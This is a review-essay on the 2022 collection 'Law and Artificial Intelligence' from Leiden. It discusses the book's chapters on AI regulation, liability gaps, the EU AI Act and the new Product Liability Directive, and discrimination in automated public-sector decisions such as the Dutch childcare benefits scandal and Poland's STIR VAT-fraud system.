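# "Law and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), edited by Bart Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga

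## The book, its authors and its readers

*Law and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of 27 chapters on how the law should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and how lawyers, lawmakers and public officials use AI in their own work. Its topics range from killer robots to value added tax. The 37 contributors include the editors, Bart Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, who are legal scholars at Leiden University in the Netherlands. T.M.C. Asser Press in The Hague published the book in July 2022 as volume 35 of its Information Technology and Law Series. It has xii + 569 pages.

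The publisher aims the book at readers without a background in technology. They include academics in law, ethics, sociology, politics and public administration, and people who come across AI at work, such as judges, prosecutors, police officers and policy advisers.

The book appeared in 2022, while the European Union's main law on AI was still a proposal and a few months before the chatbot ChatGPT brought AI into daily use. Much of its interest now is in seeing which of its arguments have held up.

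### A Leiden project

The idea for the book came from SAILS, a Leiden research programme on the social and legal implications of AI. The university's Executive Board funds the programme, and Custers coordinates it for the law faculty. Its researchers include data scientists, computer scientists, mathematicians, psychologists, linguists, doctors, archaeologists, lawyers and philosophers. According to Leiden University's *eLaw publishes a new book on Law and AI*, scholars affiliated with SAILS wrote many of the chapters. Most of the work took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the editors signed their acknowledgements in May 2022.

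Custers, who has a background in law and physics, is professor of law and data science and directs eLaw, the law school's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. He advised successive Dutch ministers of justice from 2009 to 2013, then headed a department of the justice ministry's research centre until 2016. Fosch-Villaronga was an assistant professor at eLaw when the book came out. He has a doctorate in law, science and technology from Bologna, works mainly on robots in healthcare, and in 2020 served on a European Commission group that helped revise the EU's product safety rules. The book's chapters on AI in criminal law, liability for AI in healthcare and automated care for the elderly reflect these interests.

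Specialists reviewed the chapters before publication. Custers and Fosch-Villaronga write in their acknowledgements that several of the book's own authors served as reviewers, and they thank ten outside scholars by name. Such review gives some assurance that a person who knows the field has read a chapter and could object to errors. It gives less assurance of independence, because an author who reviews a fellow author has a stake in the volume being published on time. In the acknowledgements, the editors do not state how many reviewers read each chapter, whether reviewers knew whose work they were reading, or whether they turned anything down.

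The people behind the book also formed a fairly small circle. The editors wrote or co-wrote four of the 27 chapters. Hadassah Drukarch, the research assistant who handled communication with authors and reviewers, co-wrote one of those four, and Simone van der Hof, editor-in-chief of the whole book series, works at eLaw too. Such arrangements are common in edited volumes and don't indicate poor work. But "peer-reviewed" means less here than for an article that a journal sent to strangers, so it is safer to judge each chapter by its argument.

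### What the 27 chapters cover

The book has five parts of very unequal size. Each page count below runs from the first page of one part to the first page of the next.

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Contributors | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 3 (1–3) | 70 | Custers, Fosch-Villaronga, de Kleijn, Häuselmann | History of AI; its techniques |
| II. Public Law | 9 (4–12) | 166 | Morondo Taramundi, López Belloso, Longo, Custers, Bal and others | Discrimination, disability, autonomous weapons, social media, immigration, criminal law, tax fraud |
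| III. Private Law | 8 (13–20) | 174 | De Conca, de Graaf, Wuisman, Prifti, Bertolini, Smits and others | Liability, care, intellectual property, company boards, competition |
| IV. Legal Practice | 3 (21–23) | 64 | Weinstein, Drahmann, Meuwese, Zarra | Lawyers' views of AI, lawmaking, analysis of legal scholarship |
| V. The Future of AI | 4 (24–27) | 84 | Verheij, Biber, Capasso, Mahler, Liu, Sobocki | AI as law, mental integrity, artificial general intelligence, policy |

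The book is mainly about regulating AI. Although "Applying AI in Legal Practice" is half of the subtitle, the part called Legal Practice takes up only about a ninth of the book. Only one chapter in that part, Stuart Weinstein's on lawyers' perceptions of AI, mentions practising lawyers in its title. That share slightly understates the book's coverage of practice, since some chapters on officials' use of AI are elsewhere. Under Public Law, Custers's overview of criminal law covers procedure as well as offences, and Aleksandra Bal writes about models that help tax authorities detect fraud.

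No chapter title mentions courts, transparency or data protection. Titles are only a rough guide to content, and it is hard to write about black-box models, whose workings nobody can readily explain to the people affected, without discussing transparency. The lack of a chapter on data protection is more surprising, because privacy is one of Custers's specialities and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, had applied since 2018 and was the most important existing constraint on many AI systems in Europe. The only legal systems named in the titles are those of the Netherlands and the EU, so readers from elsewhere have to work out how the material applies to their own law.

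### The AI Act, before and after

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, fifteen months before the book appeared. The act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and imposes more duties on riskier uses. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm. Most of the duties apply to the next tier, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, or because the act lists its use. The listed uses include some in recruitment, education, creditworthiness, policing, migration and the administration of justice. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight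 possible, and show that they comply before they sell. Some other systems carry only disclosure duties. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most remaining uses carry hardly any new duties.

The EU adopted the act in June 2024 with one large addition, a set of duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These models did not fit well into the 2021 tiers. The tiers depend on how a system is used, and the maker of a model like the one behind ChatGPT cannot know in advance everything people will use it for. The final act requires makers to document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

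The duties start in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of such models since August 2026. All of these are in force as of December 2026. For high-risk AI, the 2024 text set August 2026 as the start for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who relies on a high-risk duty should therefore check the current consolidated text.

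The EU's AI Act kept the basic design of the 2021 proposal, so a chapter that reasons from the risk tiers still has a sound basis. Readers need another source for the rules on general-purpose models.

### Introductions to AI for lawyers

Custers and Fosch-Villaronga open the volume with a 26-page introduction and overview titled "Humanizing Machines". Roy de Kleijn follows with a historical overview that compares artificial and biological intelligence. In its announcement of the book, Leiden University leaves open whether AI requires regulation at all, while the publisher assumes it does and promises a discussion of how AI "could and should be regulated".

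Andreas Häuselmann's *Disciplines of AI* (2022), chapter 3, is the technical primer for the chapters that follow. It compares definitions of AI and then explains five branches of the field: machine learning, automated reasoning, computer vision, affective computing (the recognition of emotions by computer) and natural language processing. A modified version appears in Häuselmann's Leiden doctoral thesis, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (2024). The thesis uses a working definition in which an AI system is autonomous, meaning it can make decisions and perform tasks on its designer's behalf, and adaptive, meaning it learns from its environment.

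The thesis also shows the level at which Häuselmann explains machine learning to lawyers. In supervised learning, a person gives an algorithm a set of examples with the right answers attached, such as pictures labelled "lion", "horse" or "cow". The algorithm adjusts its parameters until its predictions fit those answers as well as possible. The person then tests it on pictures outside that set, because the aim is to get new cases right. The technique is called classification when the answer is a category and regression when it is a number, such as a share price or a viewer's age. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for patterns in data without being given answers, for example by sorting an online shop's customers into groups with similar habits. Its results are harder to check because there is no right answer to compare them with.

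A lawyer who understands this much can ask useful questions about a system that scores offenders or job applicants, such as who chose the examples, who labelled them, and which cases, if any, the system was tested on. The field moved between the two versions, as one small change shows. Natural language processing, the branch behind chatbots, is last of the five branches listed in the chapter's abstract but second, after machine learning, in the 2024 thesis.

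### Weapons and social media

Valeria Chiappini Koscina's chapter, in the part on public law, concerns criminal responsibility for grave breaches of international humanitarian law (the law of war) by lethal autonomous weapon systems. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. A war crime requires a person who acted with intent, such as a soldier who wilfully killed civilians. If a weapon picks the target itself, the commander who deployed it, the operator and the programmer may all lack that intent. One possible solution is command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors answer for crimes they should have prevented or punished. Three months after the book appeared, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) discussed this doctrine in a report on human responsibility for such weapons. A separate chapter of the report covers how states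 can investigate a suspected violation involving an autonomous weapon.

In *The Risks of Social Media Platforms for Democracy* (2022), Erik Longo argues that personalised feeds enclose people in "information cocoons" or filter bubbles, which limit the political ideas they encounter, and that closed online spaces where like-minded people gather threaten democracy and liberty. As a remedy, Longo analyses an approach to regulation based on how people pay for the platforms' services. In October 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. The act meets part of Longo's call for new regulation, but it largely preserves the advertising model that funds the platforms.

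### Intellectual property, boards and prices

Jan Smits and Tijn Borghuis contributed a chapter on intellectual property rights and generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or music. The book came out four months before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT had more than 100 million active users in less than two months (Neuwirth, 2025, *Intellectual property law and generative artificial intelligence*).

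Scholars still disagree about how much this changed. Neuwirth considers it a fundamental mistake to think that AI is driving copyright, and intellectual property law with it, into a serious crisis. Dusollier, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025) are more worried. In *Copyright and Generative AI*, an opinion of the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, they find that the EU's 2019 copyright directive and the AI Act together leave legal uncertainties that need urgent attention. The subject of Smits and Borghuis's chapter is still unsettled, but the law around it has changed. The chapter appeared two years before the AI Act introduced copyright duties for general-purpose models, so it does not cover them.

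Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga write about the legal implications of giving AI some autonomy on company boards. The subject seemed more exotic in 2022 than it does now. *Are boards ready for AI?* (2025), from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy Deloitte that asked corporate leaders for their three main priorities for the coming year. Wider use of AI was the most common choice, selected by 43 per cent. ECGI also notes that the AI Act does not directly assign duties to boards, which leaves the matter to company law.

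Montagnani and Passador (2026) see a problem with the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who decide carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. Courts defer on the assumption that the decision came from human judgment under uncertainty. If an algorithm in effect determined the outcome, the reason for deference becomes doubtful. This problem already arises when directors follow a system's recommendation without being able to say why it is right, even if the board has no robot director.

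Two chapters deal with competition law. Gera van Duijvenvoorde looks for principles for a fair market in the book's longest chapter, which runs to thirty pages. Rebecca Owens examines how EU competition law can protect shoppers from personalised shopping and algorithmic pricing, in which software sets prices from data about rivals or customers. The law's main tools are bans on agreements that restrict competition and on the abuse of a dominant position. Both are hard to apply to a shop that acts alone, has little market power and charges one customer more than another.

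Sümeyye Elif Biber and Marianna Capasso's chapter, on the right to mental integrity and technologies that enhance human cognition, is the furthest from everyday legal practice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity in the same sentence as physical integrity, but courts have had far more occasion to define interference with the body than with the mind.

### Reception and rival collections

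A search found no scholarly reviews of the book, though librarians and bibliographers have listed it. High Point University in North Carolina includes it in a library guide, with the publisher's description and no assessment. The legal research blog beSpacific lists it under "Recommended Books", again in the publisher's words, and the Social Science Research Council in New York has a bare entry for it in a citation library. Such entries are not evidence of influence, since they may reflect a librarian's judgement or only a bulk purchase of e-books.

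The price may have kept some of the intended readers away. *Law and Artificial Intelligence* is not open access, and the publisher lists the e-book at about $80 and the printed copy at about $100. A professor can usually read it through a university subscription, but a public prosecutor or a lawyer in a small firm often cannot. Only some chapters are available free. The Dutch Open Universiteit has recorded 22 downloads from its page for *Disciplines of AI*. The University of Florence keeps its copy of Longo's chapter closed to the public.

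At least two other collections cover topics missing from the Leiden volume. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2021), edited by Jan De Bruyne and Cedric Vanleenhove, has more on work and money, with chapters on labour law, social security, insurance and credit scoring. Part of the book is specifically Belgian. It also has chapters on predicting the outcome of disputes and on AI arbitrators, subjects close to legal practice that don't appear in any title in the Leiden book.

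*The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, a later collection edited by Smuha, has 20 chapters, of which six are on ethics and philosophy, six on law and policy, and eight on sectors such as education, media and finance. Unlike the Leiden volume, it has a chapter on data protection, and it also has one on the final AI Act, so it is the better place to start for current EU law. However, it has no chapter on how lawyers use AI, or on tax fraud, immigration or company boards. Both books cover liability, but the Leiden volume does so in more detail, with separate chapters on liability gaps, contracts and healthcare, while the handbook has only one chapter, on tort.

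## Who pays when AI causes harm

Chapters 13 to 15 of the volume are about who must compensate people harmed by AI, and chapter 16 covers automated care, where the victims would often be frail. The broadest of the four is *Bridging the liability gaps* by Silvia De Conca (2022) of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It defines a liability gap as a situation where the existing rules apply, but some inherent characteristic of AI makes the outcome unsatisfying, particularly for the injured person. Some rule nearly always applies, but the victim loses under it or finds that proving the case costs more than the claim is worth.

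### A claim against the bank

In one of De Conca's hypothetical scenarios, a woman called Alice suffers discrimination in her dealings with "The Bank". Suppose she applies for a credit card. The bank uses a model that a software firm built and trained on past loan records, and the model gives her a far lower limit than it gives men with similar finances.

To claim in contract, Alice must show that the bank broke an obligation to her and that the breach caused her loss. As an applicant, she may not have a contract yet. De Conca notes that whether the relationship is contractual or pre-contractual depends on the documents exchanged and the country. Even if she has a contract, the bank is not automatically liable under it, because the wrong is discrimination, which the law prohibits whatever the parties agreed.

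Under fault-based liability, which needs no contract, Alice must prove that someone acted wrongfully or carelessly and that this caused her loss. Three features of AI make this hard. The model is autonomous, so no employee decided to treat women worse, and the bank can say that it chose and tested the software with care. The model is also opaque. To show that her sex made a difference, Alice would need other people's limits and some insight into how the model set them, but she sees only her own limit. Finally, the model has many contributors, so the bank can blame the software firm, which can blame whoever supplied the data. Another obstacle predates AI. Her loss is purely financial, without injury or property damage, and European countries differ widely on when they compensate such losses.

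Under strict liability, Alice would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But legislators have mostly applied it to particular sources of danger, such as animals and motor vehicles, and a credit model is not one of them. She would still have to prove that the model caused her loss, which would be hard because the model is opaque.

Product liability is a form of strict liability that falls on the producer. Under the EU's 1985 directive, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive does not mention software, and lawyers disputed whether it covered any. An AI system's opacity makes a defect hard to prove, and if the system keeps learning after its sale, the producer can argue that the defect arose later. Alice's claim would fail even without these difficulties, because the directive provides compensation only for death, injury and damage to private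 property, not for a low credit limit.

### How the Apple Card investigation ended

The chapter's notes cite a real dispute of this kind. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including a co-founder of Apple, made similar complaints. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. De Conca notes that no outcome seemed to be available by February 2021, but the department published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) a month later.

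The department found no unlawful discrimination. Its regression analysis of applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. At the department's request, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, explained its decision on every person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers had to wait six months before appealing against a credit limit, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

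This result weakens the Apple Card as an example of discrimination, but it does not settle whether such scoring is fair. The department warned that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and comparing people with equal credit characteristics cannot detect that.

The case is better evidence for De Conca's point about proof. The department had several thousand pages of records, interviews with applicants and the bank's own data, while the applicants had only their credit limits. The model was opaque to the applicants but evidently not to the bank, which could list the reasons for its decisions. American law required the bank to explain refusals of credit, but not low limits. In cases like this one, a right to see the evidence would remove much of the applicants' disadvantage without requiring a more explainable model.

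### Insurance, companies and legal personhood

De Conca weighs several remedies. Contract law could oblige the bank to promise fair treatment, but legislators would have to impose that promise because customers don't negotiate a bank's terms. Mandatory insurance, like that for cars, ensures that there is money once someone is liable. It does not help a victim who cannot show that anyone is liable, unless the policy pays regardless of liability. Company law could place an AI system in a separate company with its own assets, and victims could sue that company.

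Legal personhood would go further and make the AI system itself the defendant. The European Parliament raised this idea for robots in 2017, but the Commission did not take it up. The main objection is that a computer program owns nothing, so personhood would widen the gap in compensation that it was meant to close. The victim would win a judgment that nobody pays, while the bank and the software firm would keep the profits.

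Defenders of personhood can answer that a new company also owns nothing until people put money into it. The law could require an AI system to have a minimum fund or an insurance policy before it is registered. The victim would then have one defendant able to pay, and would not have to find out which contributor made the mistake. This would meet the objection about money, but only because the fund or the insurer pays. A law that made the bank carry the same insurance would get the victim the same sum without creating a new kind of person, and the bank would still have a reason to choose its software carefully. Personhood would not help Alice, because she already has a defendant that can pay and her difficulty is proving her case.

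De Conca concludes that protecting individuals, particularly their dignity, rights and interests, must guide the choice of remedy. This principle counts against any form of legal personhood for AI that mainly shields manufacturers. It doesn't favour either insurance or strict liability, since both can protect victims if legislators design them well. It counts most strongly against rules that leave a whole type of harm without compensation.

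The chapter also cites De Conca's 2020 conference paper on "liability from social contact", a doctrine Italian courts use. Under this doctrine, a relationship of trust can create contract-like duties even without a contract. This might help Alice, because the bank could owe her a duty before it accepted her application, and it would then have to show that it had met that duty.

### Companies that use someone else's AI

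Chapter 14 is narrower and more optimistic about existing law. De Graaf and Wuisman reworked it into a Dutch article that is free to read, *Contractuele aansprakelijkheid voor het gebruik van AI-systemen* (2021). The article covers a case in which a company buys an AI system and uses it to perform a contract, and the system acts autonomously and harms the customer. The customer must prove a breach, a loss and a causal link. The company can then try three defences.

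A party sued for breach of contract over its AI system can argue that there was no breach because the system was state of the art. The Dutch Supreme Court gave this defence some support in June 2020, in two cases about medical implants. Equipment must be suitable when it is used, but if it was state of the art then, a later scientific finding that it was unsuitable does not by itself mean there was a breach. De Graaf and Wuisman apply the same reasoning to a security firm whose AI misses a burglar on camera. The firm is in breach if the system was unsuitable by the standards of the day, but not if only later research shows the weakness. They point out that this defence leaves a victim worse off in contract than in product liability, because a customer who cannot show a breach loses the right to demand performance or end the contract as well as the right to compensation.

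The company may next argue that it had no influence over what the system learned. This may show that it was not at fault, if it took care in buying, maintaining and checking the system. But under article 6:77 of the Dutch Civil Code, a company is liable for unsuitable equipment even without fault, unless that would be unreasonable. De Graaf and Wuisman see little reason for an exception, because the company chose to use AI, profits from it and can be expected to know more about it than the customer.

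The last defence is that article 6:77 covers only "things", which the code defines as tangible objects that people can control, and software is not tangible. De Graaf and Wuisman answer that a court should look at the rule's purpose, which was partly to stop companies from shifting blame to the makers of equipment they profit from using. That purpose applies equally to software, so they expect the defence to fail.

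If they are right, a customer with a contract faces only a small gap in Dutch law, mainly where the system was state of the art. This reasoning doesn't help people without a contract, who include a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot and, in most cases, Alice.

### Hospitals and operators

Chapter 15, by Prifti, Stamhuis and Heine, covers the operator's civil liability for AI systems in healthcare. A patient usually has a contract with the hospital or doctor, so chapter 14's analysis carries over easily. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would make operators of AI liable to anyone the system harmed, with or without a contract. De Graaf and Wuisman explain that the proposal distinguished a frontend operator, who has some control over the system and benefits from its use, from a backend operator, who is usually the developer or provides maintenance and support.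 If a hospital used diagnostic software, the hospital would be the frontend operator and the software firm the backend operator, and the patient could claim the full amount from either.

The proposal made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, up to a maximum amount. Operators of other systems were liable only for fault, and could escape liability by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates. Neither group could argue in its defence that the system had acted autonomously. De Graaf and Wuisman see a practical difficulty with the required care, because a developer can often take precautions that a user cannot, yet the proposal treated the two as one operator towards the victim. They could divide the liability between themselves only afterwards.

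### Is there a gap at all?

In 2025 the European Parliament returned to the question with *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study written for its legal affairs committee by an outside expert, Andrea Bertolini. The study calls for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible (Bertolini, 2025). Bertolini directs a European research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI and, given the shared name and field, is almost certainly the Bertolini who wrote chapter 16 with Arian. The study is a better guide to Bertolini's view of EU liability law than that chapter, which is about care, because the study is later and covers the whole subject.

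Bertolini and De Conca want similar things for victims but describe the problem differently. De Conca starts from gaps in the existing rules. Bertolini considers the argument over gaps misleading, because general contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) can stretch to cover new harms. For Bertolini, the problem is that it does so unpredictably, at high cost and differently in each country. On this view, a new law should be judged by whether it would bring clearer results and cheaper access to justice. This test is harder to meet than showing that a victim might lose, which explains why Bertolini would reject reforms that help victims a little but add complexity.

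Bertolini disagrees more directly with De Graaf and Wuisman. They noticed that the Parliament's 2020 proposal, read literally, did not require a breach of contract, a wrongful act or a defect. They took this for a mistake and read such a requirement into the text. Bertolini would abandon fault for high-risk systems and make whoever controls the system and profits from it pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a robot drops a nursing home resident although the manufacturer designed it carefully and the home maintained it well. If liability requires a failing, the resident may bear the loss. Under Bertolini's rule, the operator pays, insures against the risk and passes the cost on in its prices. The rule suits physical injuries better than credit decisions. It is usually clear that the robot caused the injury, but someone must still decide whether a refusal of credit was a harm or a correct judgement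 of risk.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU chose a more modest reform. In September 2022, two months after the book appeared, the Commission proposed a new directive on product liability and a separate one on liability for AI. Only the product directive became law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so both will apply for years.

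| Point | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | Counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud services |
| Access to evidence | No rule | The defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible |
| Proof | The victim proves defect, damage and causal link | The same, but courts must presume a defect or causal link in certain cases |
| Defect that arises after sale | Normally a defence | No defence if it comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control |
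| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not mentioned | Covered, unless the data are for professional use |

The presumptions address opacity. If the manufacturer refuses to comply with a court order to disclose the robot's logs, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the resident shows an obvious malfunction during normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. De Graaf (2023) explains in *Buitencontractuele aansprakelijkheid van producenten van AI-systemen* that a breach of the AI Act's product requirements can trigger such a presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the resident need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

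Under the directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. But manufacturers still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for AI whose behaviour surprises its makers. Member states may exclude the defence for particular products.

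Bertolini thinks the reform changes procedure but keeps the old limits. Liability still depends on whether a product was unsafe, and it does not cover damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive machine malfunctions and is wrecked. Bertolini also argues that the 1985 directive failed victims, because few sued under it and fewer won. That evidence is incomplete, since counts of judgments miss the claims that insurers settle out of court. The new rules on evidence address at least part of the complaint, but courts will need some years of cases to show how much.

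The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and importers, so hospitals and other businesses that merely use AI remain largely subject to national law. De Graaf remarked in a 2023 article that the Commission's two proposals neglected the liability of users. Chapter 14 therefore remains useful in practice. The directive leaves contractual claims intact. Its treatment of software as a product lends some support to De Graaf and Wuisman's reading of article 6:77, but doesn't bind a court on that point.

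Member states must have legislation implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026. The Dutch government introduced its bill, which amends Books 6 and 7 of the Civil Code, on 18 February 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Koninklijke boodschap* (2026), the royal message to the lower house. The Tweede Kamer's justice committee adopted its report, the *Verslag* (2026), on 15 April, and the government has since replied to the committee's questions. Anyone with a Dutch case will need to check whether the bill has become law. If the bill misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though Dutch courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

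### What Alice can claim now

Alice meets the first requirements of the new directive. The credit model is a product even if the bank uses it over the internet, and if the bank had developed the model for its own use, it would count as the manufacturer. But the directive doesn't cover the kind of damage she has suffered. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that discrimination and pure economic loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". The disclosure rule and the presumptions don't help her, because they apply only to claims for damage that the directive covers. She might have a case if the refusal had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would also have to show that the model was unsafe, and it would be odd to call a low credit limit unsafe.

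The AI Liability Directive was supposed to help people like Alice. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes it as filling the product directive's gaps on risks such as discrimination. The directive would have kept fault-based liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring of individuals. If Alice proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed that it led to the model's output, but she would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss.

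The Commission later withdrew the proposal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that many members of the European Parliament criticised the decision. Bertolini considers the original text worse than no directive at all, because courts would have struggled to fit it to very different national rules and it would have stood in the way of something better. Bertolini also warns that without EU rules each country will go its own way, as Germany has already done with automated driving. In Alice's case, this judgement on the proposal seems too harsh, because the disclosure rule would have given her a way to obtain the evidence that only a regulator could get in the Apple Card case.

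The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it is public law, which authorities enforce. De Graaf and Veldt (2022) point out in *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability* that the draft did not harmonise private remedies. Alice must therefore rely on equal treatment law, data protection law and her country's general rules on wrongful acts, all of which the new product directive leaves unchanged. By De Conca's standard, the protection of individuals and their dignity, the EU has improved the position of people whom AI physically injures but done little for those it treats unfairly.

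## Discrimination and unexplained decisions in public law

Public authorities use automated systems to choose which taxpayers to audit, sort visa applications and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Some people complain that such a system treats their group worse than others, and some that nobody will explain their result. A published rule that adds risk points for a foreign passport is clear but discriminatory, while a secret model may treat every group alike. The two problems often occur together, though, because someone who cannot see the reasons for a decision will struggle to prove that they were discriminatory.

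Families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suffered both discrimination and unexplained decisions. The tax administration scored parents for their risk of fraud. According to *Error 404*, an article in the criminal law journal eucrim, the model systematically raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality, and parents labelled as fraudsters had to pay back €35,000 on average. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials checked high-scoring files by hand but received no information on why the scores were high, so they could not have given the parents a reason. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

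### Anti-discrimination law and its limits

In chapter 4, Dolores Morondo Taramundi examines the contribution and limits of anti-discrimination law when machines make decisions. EU law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An authority can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

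A developer can easily avoid direct discrimination on paper by deleting ethnicity from the data, but the model may still rely on postcode, language or income, which often reveal it. The victim then usually has to argue indirect discrimination, and the authority can reply that accurate detection of fraud or crime justifies the disadvantage. Like Alice with her credit limit, the victim also lacks the figures on how others fared. Some people have no claim because a model can single out groups that no law protects, such as the tenants of one housing estate. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers work, education, social protection and access to goods and services, but not policing, so a suspect whom the police have profiled must usually rely on fundamental rights or data protection law instead.

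Nardocci (2026), in *Discrimination Revised*, discusses the view that AI discrimination differs in kind from human discrimination because the machine supplements the human decision-maker and sometimes has the main role in the decision. The postcode example only partly supports this view, because employers and banks used postcodes to exclude people long before machine learning. An AI system can now exclude people by postcode without anyone having chosen the postcode for that purpose, so there may be no one whose motives a court can examine. Indirect discrimination is the more useful of the existing concepts because it does not depend on motive.

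Computer scientists have tried to measure fairness. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares their measures with the legal rules and shows where the two coincide and differ. It cites Wachter and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that EU law depends too much on context to be automated. A developer can therefore test a model for unequal results, but a court must still decide whether those results are justified.

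### Gender, disability and immigration

María López Belloso's chapter 5 proposes a feminist and intersectional approach to gender bias. An intersectional approach looks at combinations of characteristics, such as gender and skin colour, because averages can hide differences between these groups. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

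Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen (2022), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 6, object to such programs because gender identity is internal and subjective, so a camera cannot detect it, however good the data. They also describe a study of Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. The tool rated drag queens' tweets as more toxic than those of white supremacists, because it failed to recognize when people were reclaiming insults used against them.

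Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen recommend more diverse design teams and datasets that represent every group equally. They are too optimistic when they write that equal representation can eliminate bias from the data. It would help a skin cancer program trained on data from few dark-skinned patients, but it would not correct labels that record past prejudice. They also complain that the draft AI Act mentions gender equality only once. The final act encourages diverse development teams and attention to gender equality, but only in an article on voluntary codes of conduct.

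Elisavet Athanasia Alexiadou's chapter 7 takes a human rights approach to AI in the employment of disabled people. Statistics are least useful here because disabilities vary so much that a developer may have only a handful of examples of each, and because EU law entitles a disabled applicant to reasonable accommodation, an adjustment for that particular person. A video interview program that marks down slurred speech could reject disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same overall rate and still treat an applicant who had a stroke unfairly.

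In Chapter 10, Clarisse Laupman, Laurianne-Marie Schippers and Marilia Papaléo Gagliardi examine immigration systems in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and a European pilot project. They conclude that automated immigration decisions have probably discriminated against migrants from the start, and call for regular bias checks and openness about the variables used. In a British case that supports them, the Home Office sorted visa applicants into risk groups partly by nationality, and dropped the system in 2020 after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court. The campaigners could bring the case because they had found out that nationality was one of the variables.

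### A secret score for VAT fraud

In chapter 12, *Black-Box Models as a Tool to Fight VAT Fraud* (2022), Aleksandra Bal doubts that the main example, a Polish system called STIR, respects taxpayers' rights. Bal's *Ruled by Algorithms* (2019), a shorter version of the chapter, explains how STIR works. Every day, banks send a clearing house the details of all business accounts and transactions. The clearing house uses a secret algorithm to give each business a risk score, which it passes to the tax administration. If the score and an official's own assessment point to fraud, the administration can block the account for 72 hours, and for up to three months if it has good reason to expect more than €10,000 in unpaid tax. It can also cancel the business's VAT registration without telling the owner.

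There is a good case for speed and secrecy. Before STIR, the administration needed two months to detect a carousel fraud, in which companies pass goods across borders to exploit VAT rules, and by then the money could be gone. Fraudsters who knew the criteria could arrange their payments to avoid a high score. In 2018 STIR covered 3.4 million businesses and gave nearly 30,000 of them a high score, but the administration blocked the accounts of only 23.

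Bal takes these figures as evidence that officials do more than simply accept the score, and concludes that the GDPR's restrictions on purely automated decisions do not apply to STIR. That seems right for blocked accounts, but the figures do not cover cancelled VAT registrations. Bal also overstates the restrictions by saying that governments need the person's consent. National law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble gives the prevention of tax evasion as an example.

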